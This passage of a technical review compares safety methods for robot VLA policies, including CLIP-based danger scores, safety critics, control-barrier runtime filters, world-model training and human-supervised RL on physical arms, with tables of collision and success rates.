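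Some of the improvement in the Hard setting may have come from driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of rollouts had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. In a separate racing task, no policy completed the first stage of the route in 1,000 rollouts, and the policies with lower costs had mostly travelled less.

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming investigated what the score was measuring. They applied it to racing policies that had never trained with it and so could not have adapted to it. Across 130 collisions, a confidence value based on the difference between the safe and dangerous captions began to fall about 20 steps before impact. The value therefore contained some early information, but this did not seem to come from the hazard. The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and only 0.34 when it was close,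 and the smaller drop could have been due to chance.

The captions provide a better explanation. Most of them described a car on a racetrack, and 73% of the drop remained when Tetteh and Fleming scored only what all the captions had in common. Adding negations to the safe captions hardly changed the result. The score seems to fall when the view stops looking like a car on a track, which often happens before a crash. In the racing task, the drop was clear only from the car's own viewpoint, and in another task it appeared only from above, so a robot developer who moved a camera could lose such a signal without noticing.

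The most useful experiment in the October study replaced the confidence value during training in MetaDrive's Hard setting, using a constant for one group of policies and values recorded in a different rollout for another.

| Confidence value | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|
| No CLIP signal | 28.1% |
| Calculated from the current image | 19.2% |
| Constant | 17.6% |
| Recorded in another rollout | 21.0% |

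The constant value worked about as well as the real one, so the policies may have benefited from a steady reward bonus rather than from information about danger. The study was too small to show that the two are equivalent, or to reliably detect a gap as small as the one between the constant value and no signal.

These agents were small networks that controlled simulated vehicles from numerical observations, not VLAs. Comparing an image with captions is also different from asking a model specific questions about it, so the studies do not refute ShieldVLA's approach. They do suggest a useful control, in which Tayal and Nambi could train ShieldVLA with rubric scores recorded in other rollouts. If the robot became just as safe, the improvement could not have come from recognising danger in the current image.

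### Hazards that the costs leave out

SafeVLA's binary costs ignore contact force, and because the robot moves in fixed increments, the policy cannot learn to approach fragile objects more slowly. ShieldVLA's graded scores do not solve this problem, because a gripper resting on a glass can look much like one about to crack it. A developer could turn a force measure such as Fan and colleagues' severity index into a training cost if the simulated forces were realistic enough.

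A binary collision cost also doesn't record near misses. Suppose a policy hits a glass in 1% of rollouts and passes within a few millimetres of it in another 30%. About 92% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no collision, and in those groups the cost will not distinguish close passes from safer ones. ShieldVLA's questions about proximity and direction can partly fill this gap, but only as well as the scorer can judge both. A penalty for closeness also needs exceptions, since a robot has to approach an object to pick it up.

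None of SafeVLA's five rules covers people. Someone who walks into the robot's path from outside the cameras' view would not trigger the blind-spot rule, because the cameras never captured them. Treating people as ordinary obstacles would not be enough, because a bump that is harmless to a table leg could injure a child. A developer could add a separate cost for contact with people, but the robot would then have to train around simulated people who reach across the table, change direction and come up from behind.

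## Safety critics, separate safety modules and runtime filters

Constrained RL combines task reward and safety cost in the same update, so a penalty strong enough to prevent scrapes can also train the robot to stall. Three other designs separate task performance from safety more fully. ShieldVLA trains the whole policy with RL but uses either the task reward or a safety objective at each time step, depending on whether the robot seems able to stay safe. AEGIS is a runtime filter that corrects the robot's commands as it moves. It needs no training, so a developer can add it after either RL or supervised fine-tuning. A third design freezes the VLA and uses RL to train a small second network that carries out the VLA's movements around obstacles.

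### The worst moment still to come

ShieldVLA's safety critic starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative during a violation. The margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance. The value of a state is the best worst-case margin that any policy could achieve from there:

V(s) = max over π of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ], with s₀ = s

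The robot still has some way to stay safe if V(s) is zero or more, but every course of action ends in a violation if V(s) is negative. A wheeled robot 3 cm from a glass may have a positive value if it is moving slowly and a negative one if it is moving too fast to stop, although the margin is the same.

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the next step, which gives a recursive formula:

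V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Tayal and Nambi train a network to estimate a discounted version for each action:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)] }

Discounting makes the calculation converge, but it also makes the critic detect unavoidable collisions later. Suppose the margin is 10 cm at every step until an unavoidable collision, after which it stays at −1 cm. With γ = 0.99, the value is negative only in the last nine steps before the collision. With γ = 0.95, which Tayal and Nambi use for their TurtleBot, the value is negative only in the last step. At earlier steps the value is positive, even though the robot can no longer avoid the collision.

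For robots with continuous controls, training makes a second approximation by using the current policy's next action instead of the best possible one. The critic therefore estimates whether the current policy would stay safe, and it may mark a state as unrecoverable even though a better policy could return to safety.

### Switching between reward and safety

The critic controls which objective trains the policy at each step:

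L = E[ ζ L_reward + β(1 − ζ) L_safety ]

Here ζ is 1 if Q for the policy's average action exceeds a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise. L_reward is the ordinary PPO loss. L_safety is −Q, so reducing it moves the action in the direction the critic rates as safer.

In the cup task, PPO would train the arm on task reward alone while the arm crosses the open part of the table. If the hand then heads for the glasses and Q falls below δ, the update leaves out the task reward and makes the policy more likely to slow down or turn away. After training, the robot runs the policy without the critic.

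Some trade-offs remain. The weight β rises when the average cost exceeds a budget, much like a Lagrange multiplier, but it affects only the steps below the threshold. Above the threshold, the loss does not favour a path with plenty of clearance over one that barely passes.

The results depend heavily on the threshold δ. In Dubins-VL, a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, raising δ from 0 to 0.15 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while success barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. At 0.20, success fell to 0.37.

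### ShieldVLA's results

Tayal and Nambi compare ShieldVLA with SafeVLA and with VisionCBF, an earlier vision-based runtime filter. Success here means safe success.

| Environment | SafeVLA success | SafeVLA cost | VisionCBF success | VisionCBF cost | ShieldVLA success | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 0.22 | 2.66 | 0.18 | 1.31 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 0.34 | 14.6 | 0.38 | 12.1 | 0.54 | 6.90 |
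| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.59 | 1.82 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 0.34 | 8.98 | 0.18 | 6.34 | 0.49 | 5.50 |
| Franka reaching | 0.34 | 13.4 | 0.29 | 6.8 | 0.45 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five environments. The success rate rose by 0.13 on average, as Tayal and Nambi state, but their 57% reduction in cost does not follow from these figures, because the five reductions average about 47% and the summed cost falls by 55%. The Dubins-VL row also conflicts with the threshold test. At the same default threshold of 0.20, that test gave a success rate of 0.37, and its costs were already close to zero at a threshold of 0.15.

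Across three random training seeds, ShieldVLA's success rates had standard deviations of only 0.03 to 0.05, so its lead over SafeVLA is probably not due to the choice of seed. Its cost still exceeded the training budget in two environments, reaching 6.90 for the TurtleBot (budget 3.0) and 3.50 for the Franka arm (budget 2.0). TurtleBot tests could last four times as long as training rollouts, which may explain part of the TurtleBot excess.

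To test the gate separately, Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used it as a penalty at every step. On TurtleBot navigation, the penalty version had a safe success rate of 0.33 and a cost of 7.80, compared with 0.54 and 6.90 with the gate. The penalty version already had about half of SafeVLA's cost, with almost the same success rate. In this environment, the critic therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in cost and the gate for most of the extra success, although Tayal and Nambi credit the gate with the improvement over SafeVLA. The test covers only one of the five environments, and all five are simulated, so there is no evidence yet about ShieldVLA on a physical robot.

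### A filter on every command

Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced the runtime filter AEGIS along with SafeLIBERO. At the start of a rollout, a vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds it in the camera image, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS then encloses the object in the smallest ellipsoid that fits and places another ellipsoid around the robot's gripper.

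The filter uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the gap between the two ellipsoids. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

where u_VLA is the VLA's command and u is the command that the robot will carry out. The constraint limits how fast the gap may close. With 2 cm left, the gripper can approach at no more than 20 cm per second. If the VLA commands 30 cm per second towards a glass and 15 cm per second sideways, the filter in this simplified case cuts the first to 20 and leaves the second alone. AEGIS sends 20 commands per second, so each can at most halve the gap. If the VLA's command already satisfies the constraint, the filter does not change it.

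Hu, Liu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π₀.₅, using all 1,600 SafeLIBERO rollouts. In some tests the arm could move but not rotate the gripper, and in others it could do both.

| Movement allowed | Policy | Collision-free rollouts | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | π₀.₅ | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Translation only | π₀.₅ with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation and rotation | π₀.₅ | 17.1% | 57.8% |
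| Translation and rotation | π₀.₅ with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Here the filter made the robot both safer and more successful, because collisions often ruined the task without it. The exception was the Long suite with rotation, where success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu, Liu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a physical arm, but present those results only as a video.

### When the filter costs more than it saves

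*SafeDojo* re-tested AEGIS on the OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on collision-free demonstrations and got a very different result. The table, calculated from the published per-task figures, divides the Level I rollouts into four outcomes.

| Method | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.0% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 23.0% |
| SFT with AEGIS | 28.5% | 3.9% | 53.0% | 14.6% |
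| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 9.3% | 26.3% | 19.5% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 11.3% | 19.5% | 16.0% |

AEGIS had the fewest collisions of the four, with collisions in 18.5% of rollouts compared with 36.1% for SFT alone. Its successes were also the most likely to be collision-free, at 88%. But total success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%, and more than half of all rollouts ended in a harmless failure. On Level II, AEGIS reduced collisions from 29.4% to 11.5% of rollouts, but safe success also fell, from 43.4% to 30.5%.

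On the physical Franka arms, AEGIS completed 9 of 50 attempts, 8 of them safely. SFT alone had 5 safe successes, SafeVLA had 18, and SafeDojo had 35.

The different starting policies probably explain much of the disagreement. The OpenVLA-OFT policy collided far less often than plain π₀.₅, so a filter had fewer collisions to prevent but could still disrupt movements that would have worked.

Part of the filter's loss in safe success may come from the test itself, because AEGIS rollouts in the Long suite appear to have ended at 500 steps, while the other methods' rollouts often lasted longer. Without that suite, the loss shrinks from 10.5 points to about 6 on Level I but stays at about 13 on Level II.

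*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports another independent test, with π₀.₅ and moving obstacles. The obstacle moved away by a fixed distance in three conditions and moved back and forth in a fourth.

| Obstacle movement | Collisions, π₀.₅ | Collisions, AEGIS | Safe success, π₀.₅ | Safe success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away by 50 mm | 72.8% | 42.5% | 23.9% | 39.4% |
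| Away by 150 mm | 53.0% | 40.2% | 39.6% | 37.5% |
| Away by 300 mm | 46.0% | 29.2% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Back and forth over 300 mm | 59.6% | 41.7% | 37.2% | 43.9% |

AEGIS reduced collisions in every condition, but it clearly raised safe success only in the one where π₀.₅ had collided most. This may be because a filter helps more when the policy collides more often, although the conditions also differ in other ways.

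Agarwal's own filter extends AEGIS. It guards the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper and uses the camera to follow the obstacle. Across six conditions, it cut the average collision rate of π₀.₅ from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised safe success from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a small physical arm, it reduced episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16.

### Demonstrations for a filtered robot

A corrected command can move the robot into positions that its demonstrations didn't cover. Hu, Liu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the arm higher than it had been in most training examples. The policy then behaved erratically and failed to return to its target.

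SFT can reduce this problem. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the usual demonstrations with "diverse" ones, which need no obstacles and complete the same task along curved paths or paths offset to the left or right. For cases where developers know the hazard in advance, a second set shows the robot avoiding a real obstacle by passing above it or to its left or right. The total number of demonstrations stays the same, and a barrier filter handles safety at deployment.

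On a physical Franka arm, this combination reached a safe success rate of 90% in the best case, while ordinary policies had 0%. It also did better than ordinary demonstrations with both VLAs tested. The approach addresses the failure that Hu, Liu and colleagues described, and it needs neither RL nor unsafe examples.

Filtering several actions together may also help. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that correcting each action separately is a poor fit for VLAs, because they predict actions in chunks. Its filter adjusts the whole chunk at once, and in one demonstration the filter steers the robot around a bottle to complete the task.

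### A small RL policy around a frozen VLA

*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to learn the detours instead. The VLA, π₀.₅ fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations per task, still predicts each chunk of actions, but the chunk serves as a suggested path for the robot's hand, and a small network chooses the actual movements. The network receives that path, the arm's joint positions, the hand's pose, and the position and size of nearby obstacles, but no camera images.

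PPO trains the small network on a weighted sum:

r = w_task r_task + w_coll r_coll + w_guide r_guide

The first term rewards success, with a one-time bonus for grasping the object. The second is −1 whenever the robot collides or breaks a spatial limit. The third is exp(−kd), where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest upcoming part of the VLA's path. This lets the hand wait for a moving obstacle without losing the reward for following the path. If the reward instead compared the hand with the VLA's planned action at each moment, waiting would count as an error.

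This is still a fixed penalty inside one reward, and it has the same difficulties as other such penalties. But the VLA's weights never change, so RL cannot erase its existing skills.

Training goes from empty scenes to fixed obstacles and then to moving ones. A "teacher" version of the network also receives the target's position, which makes recovery easier to learn. The final "student" version doesn't receive the position and learns from both the reward and the teacher's actions. On one task, removing the teacher cut average success from 63% to 14%.

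Zou and colleagues compare the result with a barrier filter based on AEGIS and with SFT on up to 2,000 demonstrations of obstacle avoidance. The table shows averages over three simulated tasks, each with fixed and with moving obstacles.

| Method | Safe success | Rollouts with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 6.1% | 74.2% |
| SFT on avoidance demonstrations | 17.1% | 46.0% |
| Filter guarding the hand | 23.7% | 28.6% |
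| Filter guarding the hand and arm | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| VLA-Stem | 52.8% | 20.9% |

The contrast is clearest in the task of picking up a cube among fixed obstacles. The filter for hand and arm had violations in 22.5% of rollouts and succeeded safely in 15.2%, while VLA-Stem had violations in 23.2% and succeeded safely in 52.2%. The filter's other rollouts, 62% of the total, failed without a violation. Many of them failed because a small correction near the cube spoiled the grasp, or because a large detour left the VLA in an unfamiliar position.

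The comparison between VLA-Stem and the filter is fairly strong, because both used the same VLA and the exact obstacle positions, and Zou and colleagues tuned the filter for the highest safe success on each task. The comparison between RL and SFT is much weaker, because the SFT policy had to find the obstacles in camera images. Even so, the SFT results show that fine-tuning on avoidance data can reduce safe success. In the task of stacking cubes among fixed obstacles, it fell from 17.3% for the original VLA to 0.6% after the extra fine-tuning.

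VLA-Stem also worked on a physical arm without further training. With obstacles present, it reduced collision rates from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised success rates from at most 20% to 47–60%. Each combination of task and scenario had only 15 trials. The robot located the obstacles using printed markers attached to them, which a home would not have.

### What is proved and what is measured

Of these three designs, only AEGIS has a theorem that directly proves collision avoidance. Hu, Liu and colleagues assume that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the two ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. If the gripper also starts clear of the obstacle and the constraint holds throughout, the gripper and obstacle cannot touch. The theorem does not cover the elbow, the forearm or any other object in the scene.

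Real perception can easily violate these conditions. The vision-language model may identify the wrong object. The program also discards the farthest 20% of the measured points to remove noise, which can remove part of the obstacle. Hu, Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to such errors and to the unguarded arm.

Better perception alone would not prevent all violations. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the filter had the exact obstacle positions and it guarded parts of the arm, but 16% to 38% of rollouts still had violations, depending on the task. The filter was tuned for success instead of safety, which may have contributed.

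Agarwal describes further gaps between the theory and a working robot. The theory assumes continuous control, an exact model of the arm's motion and a fixed obstacle, while the real system sends discrete commands and updates the obstacle's position only periodically. Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints, and the program then executes the VLA's original command. The paper therefore presents its reduction in collisions as a measured result.

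ShieldVLA proves that repeated exact updates to its critic converge on a single answer, because each update shrinks the gap between any two estimates of Q to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.99, 69 updates are enough to halve the error. The proof does not cover a neural network that learns from limited data, and it does not show that the policy will avoid the states the critic marks as unsafe, so Tayal and Nambi describe their safety claims as empirical. VLA-Stem has no proof of safety.

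Huang and colleagues prove that adding a new set of demonstrations makes the training data more representative of the situations a robot meets when it runs with a filter, provided the new set resembles those situations more closely than the original set does. Developers cannot check that condition until they have run the robot with its filter, and the proof does not establish how often the robot will succeed.

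A runtime filter still has practical advantages over safe behavior learned through RL. A developer can inspect which object the filter selected and how large a gap it measured, and can add a new hazard without retraining. The filter's limit also applies in unfamiliar rooms if perception works there. Behavior learned through RL needs no depth camera or named obstacle at deployment, and it kept task success far higher in the SafeLIBERO comparison. None of these experiments added a filter to a VLA trained with a safety cost. Such a policy should need fewer corrections, so the filter might disrupt its task less often.

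## Risk during training

Training can be dangerous without producing a dangerous policy, and vice versa. The person recording demonstrations for SFT may bump into things, but the training itself doesn't move any hardware. In RL, the policy has to act in order to learn, and some of its early attempts fail.

Some kinds of SFT carry the same risk. HG-DAgger, for example, trains the policy to imitate a person's corrections, and the robot has to make mistakes before the person can correct them. The policy controls the robot until the person sees a mistake and takes over.

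Whether risky practice is worthwhile depends partly on how much the policy is used afterwards. Suppose practice on a real robot causes 50 collisions and lowers the collision rate from 10% to 5% of attempts. If all collisions are equally bad, then after 1,000 attempts the training has prevented as many as it caused. A fleet of robots sharing one policy would reach 1,000 attempts quickly, but the calculation doesn't hold if one of the 50 collisions injured somebody, because collisions can't then be counted as equally bad.

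### Practice in an ordinary simulator

The simplest protection is to train in simulation, where failures cause no physical damage. Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA in a simulator with 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 3D objects. Training took 15 million navigation steps, or at least 25,000 rollouts if the 600-step limit also applied in training. Even at the finished policy's average of 1.85 unsafe steps per rollout, that would mean more than 46,000 unsafe steps, and earlier versions of the policy collided more often.

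A simulator also lets developers create hazards on purpose, but someone has to build the scenes and objects, and the simulated images and contacts will differ from real ones.

### Practice in a learned world model

A world model lets the policy practise without running the ordinary simulator during RL. The one in *SafeDojo* is a video generator with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on recordings of a simulated arm. An imagined rollout and the update that follows work like this:

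1. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, and proposes a chunk of eight actions. Each action has seven numbers, six for the change in the hand's position and angle and one for the gripper.
2. The world model predicts eight new frames, one for each action.
3. A classifier scores each predicted frame for whether the task is complete.
4. A small safety network estimates the probability that each of the eight actions touches the obstacle. It works from the scene as it stood before the chunk and from the proposed actions.
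5. The policy receives the latest predicted frame and proposes the next chunk. A rollout can last 240 steps, or 512 in the Long suite, which is 30 or 64 chunks.
6. After 16 rollouts from the same start, the program turns the scores into one reward and one safety cost per rollout and updates the policy with constrained GRPO.

The reward is the average success score over all steps, so finishing sooner earns more. If a 240-step rollout keeps running after the task is complete, finishing at step 120 earns about 0.5 and finishing at step 180 earns about 0.25. The safety cost penalises a shortcut only if the safety network predicts contact.

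*SafeDojo* uses 1,500 simulated training trajectories for each of the four suites, half of them with collisions. RL in the world model adds no more collisions. *SafeDojo* counted 4,282 unsafe trajectories in training one SafeVLA policy on the Spatial suite, 5.7 times the 750 in its own data. All of these collisions were simulated, so having fewer of them prevented no real damage. Collecting the same data with a physical arm would mean 750 real collisions per suite, which would be far too many.

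*SafeDojo* tested both scoring networks on held-out data, using the world model's predictions as input. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Suite | Contact prediction, AUROC | Success classifier, accuracy | Success classifier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.97 | 96.5% | 0.93 |
| Goal | 0.95 | 97.1% | 0.99 |
| Object | 0.93 | 99.9% | 0.99 |
| Long | 0.91 | 98.4% | 0.95 |

The contact predictions are good, and far better than the danger scores of 0.50 to 0.61 that Tayal and Nambi measured for ShieldVLA. But the tasks are different, and the safety network had the advantage of a simulator's contact label for every step.

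The accuracy figures are limited evidence of performance because successful frames are rare, and a classifier that never detected success would also be right most of the time. AUROC avoids that problem but measures only ranking. If the safety network halved every probability, its AUROC would stay the same, but policies with a true contact risk twice as high would fit within the fixed cost budget of 0.2.

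### How prediction errors accumulate

An imagined rollout starts from a recorded image, but each chunk after the first builds on frames that the world model predicted, so an early error carries over into the rest of the rollout.

If each chunk shifts the predicted position of a glass by 1 mm in the same direction, the glass is 3 cm out of place after 30 chunks and 6.4 cm after 64. If the direction varies randomly along one line, the typical error is 5.5 mm after 30 chunks and 8 mm after 64. A policy that learned to clear the predicted glass by 2 cm might therefore be safe when the shifts are random but hit the real glass when they all go the same way. The policy also reacts to the faulty images, so it chooses later actions for a scene that does not exist.

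One difficulty is that the world model trains on clean recordings but then has to work from its own imperfect output. *SafeDojo* freezes the input frames in about 5% of training samples, which makes the model more tolerant of bad input.

Contact prediction was weakest in the Long suite, which is consistent with errors accumulating. But the suites also differ in their objects and movements, and Long scored almost the same as Spatial on one measure of video quality. Accuracy at each step within a single suite would be better evidence of accumulating errors, but *SafeDojo* does not report it.

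RL can make the problem worse, because training reinforces any behaviour that the world model wrongly scores as safe and successful. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter, 2026), a concept paper without results, proposes keeping imagined rollouts short and the policy close to its imitation-trained starting point. The runs reported in *SafeDojo* did not use the second safeguard. They had no KL penalty and relied on clipping alone. Short rollouts also have a drawback, because a rollout may end before a collision that an early action has made unavoidable.

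Collecting training data for the world model can reintroduce the risk the model was meant to remove. Mastouri Kashani and colleagues plan to train theirs on a mixture of demonstrations and random robot actions. The random actions produce a wider range of outcomes for the model to learn from, but on a physical arm they could be more dangerous than the actions an imitation policy takes early in RL.

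### Practice on a physical robot

Several groups now run RL on real robots and rely on people to keep the training under control. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π₀.₅ on eight tasks. They recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations per task and, where necessary, used SFT to raise the policy's success rate to about 40% before starting RL. This should avoid many of the clumsiest failures.

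During RL, the VLA generates eight action chunks and a small network adds a limited correction to each. A critic then selects the most promising of the 16 original and corrected chunks. Limiting the corrections keeps exploration close to what the VLA would do, but it does not limit force, so a small correction can still make the gripper press hard if it is already touching something.

A person watches and can override any action with a hand controller. The program stores the person's actions as training data in place of the policy's. Interventions were most common early in training and fell to zero as the policy improved.

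The table gives successes out of 30 attempts. HG-DAgger had the same kind of supervised practice but learned only by imitation.

| Task | Practice (minutes) | SFT | HG-DAgger | EXPO-FT (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg with a spatula | 18 | 16 | 18 | 30 |
| Hang the first light bulb | 18 | 23 | 18 | 30 |
| Hang the second light bulb | 35 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| Plug in the lights | 16 | 23 | 24 | 30 |
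| Scoop sweets | 20 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| Pick up a cube | 14 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Put a flower in a bottle | 14 | 14 | 24 | 30 |
| Pot a pool ball | 18 | 23 | 14 | 30 |
| Average | 19.1 | 20.5 | 22.1 | 30 |

HG-DAgger is a fairer comparison for RL than plain SFT, which involved no practice. RL outperformed HG-DAgger, which suggests that the reward added something that human corrections alone did not. Even after thirty successes in a row on any one task, the true failure rate on that task could still be almost 10%.

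The practice times are close to what the control steps alone would take at ten per second, so they appear to leave out resets and pauses for computation. Each task probably occupied the robot and its operator for much longer than 19 minutes.

Dong and colleagues also tried RL with half the interventions and with none. Both versions eventually reached 30 out of 30 but needed substantially more practice. Human help therefore shortened the period in which accidents could happen. It may also have prevented some accidents directly, but this is unknown because Dong and colleagues did not count them.

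### Larger jobs and longer practice

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained policies at the robotics company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. In each round of their method, RECAP, robots make a batch of attempts, and people label each one as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct mistakes. A value network then estimates how much longer the task will take from each moment and marks each action as better or worse than a threshold.

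The VLA trains on all the actions with these marks as an extra input, which is set to "positive" at deployment. Human corrections are always marked positive. The policy does not change during a batch, so developers can test each new version before the next round of practice.

| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
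| Fold one T-shirt, collar up | two rounds of 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |
| Assemble boxes | two rounds of 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions | throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and labelling |

On espresso making and a wider range of laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One espresso robot then ran for 13 hours straight.

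Amin and colleagues report the number of attempts rather than robot hours. If every attempt ended within the task's time limit, the practice took at most 33 hours for T-shirts and shorts and 320 hours for boxes. These are upper limits, but they suggest far more exposure to accidents than the minutes in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

RECAP's reward subtracts 1 for each time step and a large amount for failure, so it favors finishing quickly as well as succeeding. In the espresso task, dropping the filter holder or spilling coffee counts as failure, so training discourages both accidents. The lower failure rate may partly reflect fewer spills, but the published results do not separate spills from other failures.

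The robots explored only modestly, mostly repeating what the policy already preferred, with some randomness and occasional human corrections. Amin and colleagues warn that pushing the policy too strongly towards "positive" actions can make its behaviour aggressive, so they instead adjusted the threshold for marking an action as positive.

### What supervision can miss

*BEE* (2026) uses human corrections to limit RL rather than as actions to copy. A model predicts how a person would correct each proposed action and how consistent the correction would be along each dimension. If people always raised the gripper by the same amount near a glass but steered it sideways in different ways, RL would have little freedom over height and more over sideways movement. With equal amounts of practice data, the method averaged 91.2% success over three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5%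 and 42.1% for two other RL methods. It also needed the fewest interventions on each of the three real tasks.

Intervention rates are an imperfect measure of safety because an operator may take over when the robot is only stuck, or may let it knock over something unimportant. A takeover can also leave a danger out of the reward. If the arm swings towards a glass and a person stops it and finishes the task, a success-only reward gives the attempt full credit despite the near miss. A developer could log the reason for each takeover and add a safety penalty when the reason was danger.

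People may also react too slowly to stop a robot's next actions. Somebody who needs half a second to react lets five more actions through at ten commands per second, and 25 at the 50 per second that Amin and colleagues' robots use. Automatic limits can act faster, for example by stopping the arm when it leaves a permitted area or when the measured force gets too high. Dong and colleagues do not describe any such limits, and neither does the main text of Amin and colleagues' paper.

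Resets also carry risk, because someone has to reach into the robot's workspace to put the objects back after many of the attempts. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a person stepped in when the egg fell out of the pan or too many sweets landed on the table. The researchers did not publish a count of those resets, which would have been a rough measure of accidents.

Dong and colleagues do not report collisions, damage or contact forces during training, and neither does the main text of Amin and colleagues' paper. Some accidents would have done little harm, since the egg was 3D-printed. Amin and colleagues thank technicians for repairing the robots but do not say how many repairs the training caused. The results are good evidence that RL on real robots can improve task performance quickly, but they do not show how much damage the training does.

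### From simulated caution to a real arm

Training in simulation avoids these accidents only if the policy still works on the real robot. Shi and colleagues tested a policy trained in a simulator with widely varied table and background textures and then run on a real arm without further training. It completed 10.9% of pick-and-place attempts. Their own method, which used real demonstrations before and during simulated RL, reached 81.3%. Both figures measure task success, and careful behaviour could transfer better or worse. In Peng and colleagues' tests of SFT policies, violation rates in simulation barely predicted those on the physical arm.

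Zhang and colleagues demonstrate SafeVLA on real hardware but report no measured safety rates for that demonstration in the main text. *SafeDojo* reports some results for SafeVLA's training method from tests on Franka arms, with ten attempts at each of five tasks. The last column gives the possible range of collision rates, since any of the failed attempts may also have touched the box.

| Method | Success | Safe success | Attempts with a collision |
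|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20% | 10% | 10–90% |
| SafeVLA's method | 40% | 36% | 4–64% |
| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% | 6–30% |

This is encouraging evidence that safety training in simulation can carry over to a real arm. SafeDojo's adaptation to the arm used no unsafe real-robot data. But the 70% success rate is based on only 50 attempts, 35 of them successful, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The results for SafeVLA's method come from tabletop tasks, so they do not show how the original household robot would behave in a real home.

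VLA-Stem's small avoidance network, which also reduced collisions on a real arm, receives positions and sizes instead of camera images. Differences in lighting and texture therefore matter less if something else locates the obstacles accurately. Zou and colleagues leave noisy obstacle measurements and limits on contact force to future work. SafeDojo's collision labels also omit force, so neither physical test shows whether a robot that learned to touch things gently in simulation would do so in reality.
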